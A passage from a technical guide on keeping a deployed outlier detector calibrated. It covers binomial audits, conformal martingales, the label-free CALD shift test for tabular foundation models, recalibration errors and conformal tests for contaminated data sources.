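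The binomial test shows whether the detector now raises too many false alarms, which would be reason enough to act. The beta-binomial test shows whether the owner should look for a change in the inputs. At a 5% significance level, the binomial test rejects at 34 or more alarms, and the beta-binomial test at 36 or more.

An audit of this size would almost always detect a rise in the false alarm rate to 10%, but the beta-binomial test would miss a rise to 7% more than half the time. The owner should also count alarms separately for important groups, because the overall count could look normal while the detector flags 30% of night images.

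### Monitoring between audits

Audits require labels, so an owner may want an automatic warning between them. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal martingales, which accumulate evidence from a stream of p-values. One version starts at 1 and multiplies in a factor for each new input:

M = Πᵢ ε × pᵢ^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies M by 5, while a p-value of 100% halves it. If the stream stays exchangeable, the probability that M ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The 1% limit assumes that each input joins the reference set after its test, so it is only approximate for a fixed calibration set. M shrinks towards zero during long normal periods, which delays detection of a later change.

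A martingale can't tell whether a change is harmful. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to make this distinction for tabular foundation models, which predict the labels of new table rows from labelled rows supplied as context. Their test, CALD, needs no labels for the new batch:

1. Set aside a fixed group of labelled in-distribution rows, the anchor.
2. Briefly retrain the model's final layers to get the anchor right while contradicting the model's own original predictions on the new batch.
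3. Record the loss on the anchor.
4. Do the same, starting from the original model each time, for K batches that are known to be in-distribution.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the α quantile of the K in-distribution losses.

The model is confident on a familiar batch, and forcing it to contradict its own predictions interferes with the anchor. These two goals conflict less on a badly shifted batch, so the anchor loss is lower. Nguyen and colleagues prove this only for severe shifts. None of the ten benchmarks they checked met the theorem's condition, but they measured the weaker conflict that the proof relies on in nine of them.

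The probability of a false alarm on an in-distribution batch is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the target false alarm rate and K is the number of calibration batches. With the paper's 50 batches and a 5% target, this bound is about 7%. Fifty separate batches of 128 rows require 6,400 in-distribution rows.

They tested CALD by monitoring two models, TabICL and TabPFN, on 14 shifts. They called a shift harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts.

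| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silent on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| MMD, a general test for changed distributions | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance, but it was only modestly better than the plain class probability, and it raised an alarm on every batch from two of the benign shifts. Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They report that a fixed learning rate performs similarly on average.

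No monitor that works without labels can be perfect. Whether a shift is harmful depends on how many inputs move into regions where the model makes mistakes, but such a monitor responds to movement anywhere. An alarm from CALD or a martingale is therefore a good reason to run an audit, but not to change the threshold automatically.

### Recalibrating without absorbing outliers

Any change to the score, such as from retraining the network or altering how it resizes images, requires a new calibration. The owner should also recalibrate after a failed audit or a known change in the source of normal inputs, such as a new camera.

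Recent inputs are the natural source of new calibration data, but using all of them can make the detector miss more outliers. If 10% of recent inputs were outliers with an average score of 2, the new threshold in the original running example would be about 2.27, and power would fall from 64% to 39%. If the outliers then became more common, each automatic recalibration would raise the threshold further while the alarm rate stayed near 5%.

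Recalibrating only on inputs that the detector accepted sets the threshold too low, even with no outliers present, because the detector has already rejected the highest 5% of normal scores. The false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75% after one such recalibration and to 14.3% after two.

A random sample with the outliers removed by hand avoids both errors. When there are too many inputs to label, labelling only the highest scores, as Bashari and colleagues do, is a good compromise. The 500 confirmed images from the audit can also serve as a new calibration set. However, the owner would be reusing them because unusually many scored high, so the new threshold may be slightly too high. The next audit needs different images.

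*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for data from outside sources, such as scans bought from another hospital. The test uses a small sample to check whether the share of outliers exceeds a limit set by the buyer. One version counts large p-values, as Storey's correction does. Suppose the limit is 5% and the sample has 200 scans. If the source meets the limit, at least 190 scans should be in-distribution on average, and about 95 of those should have p-values above 0.5. If only 75 scans do, the source is probably too contaminated. The test also allows for chance variation in the calibration set.

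Passing this test doesn't prove that a source is clean, since a small sample may contain too little evidence. Harmless drift also reduces the number of large p-values, so the test may reject the data an owner needs after changing cameras. The test is better suited to enlarging a calibration set when normal inputs have stayed the same. After a real change, someone still has to look at the new inputs and decide which are normal.
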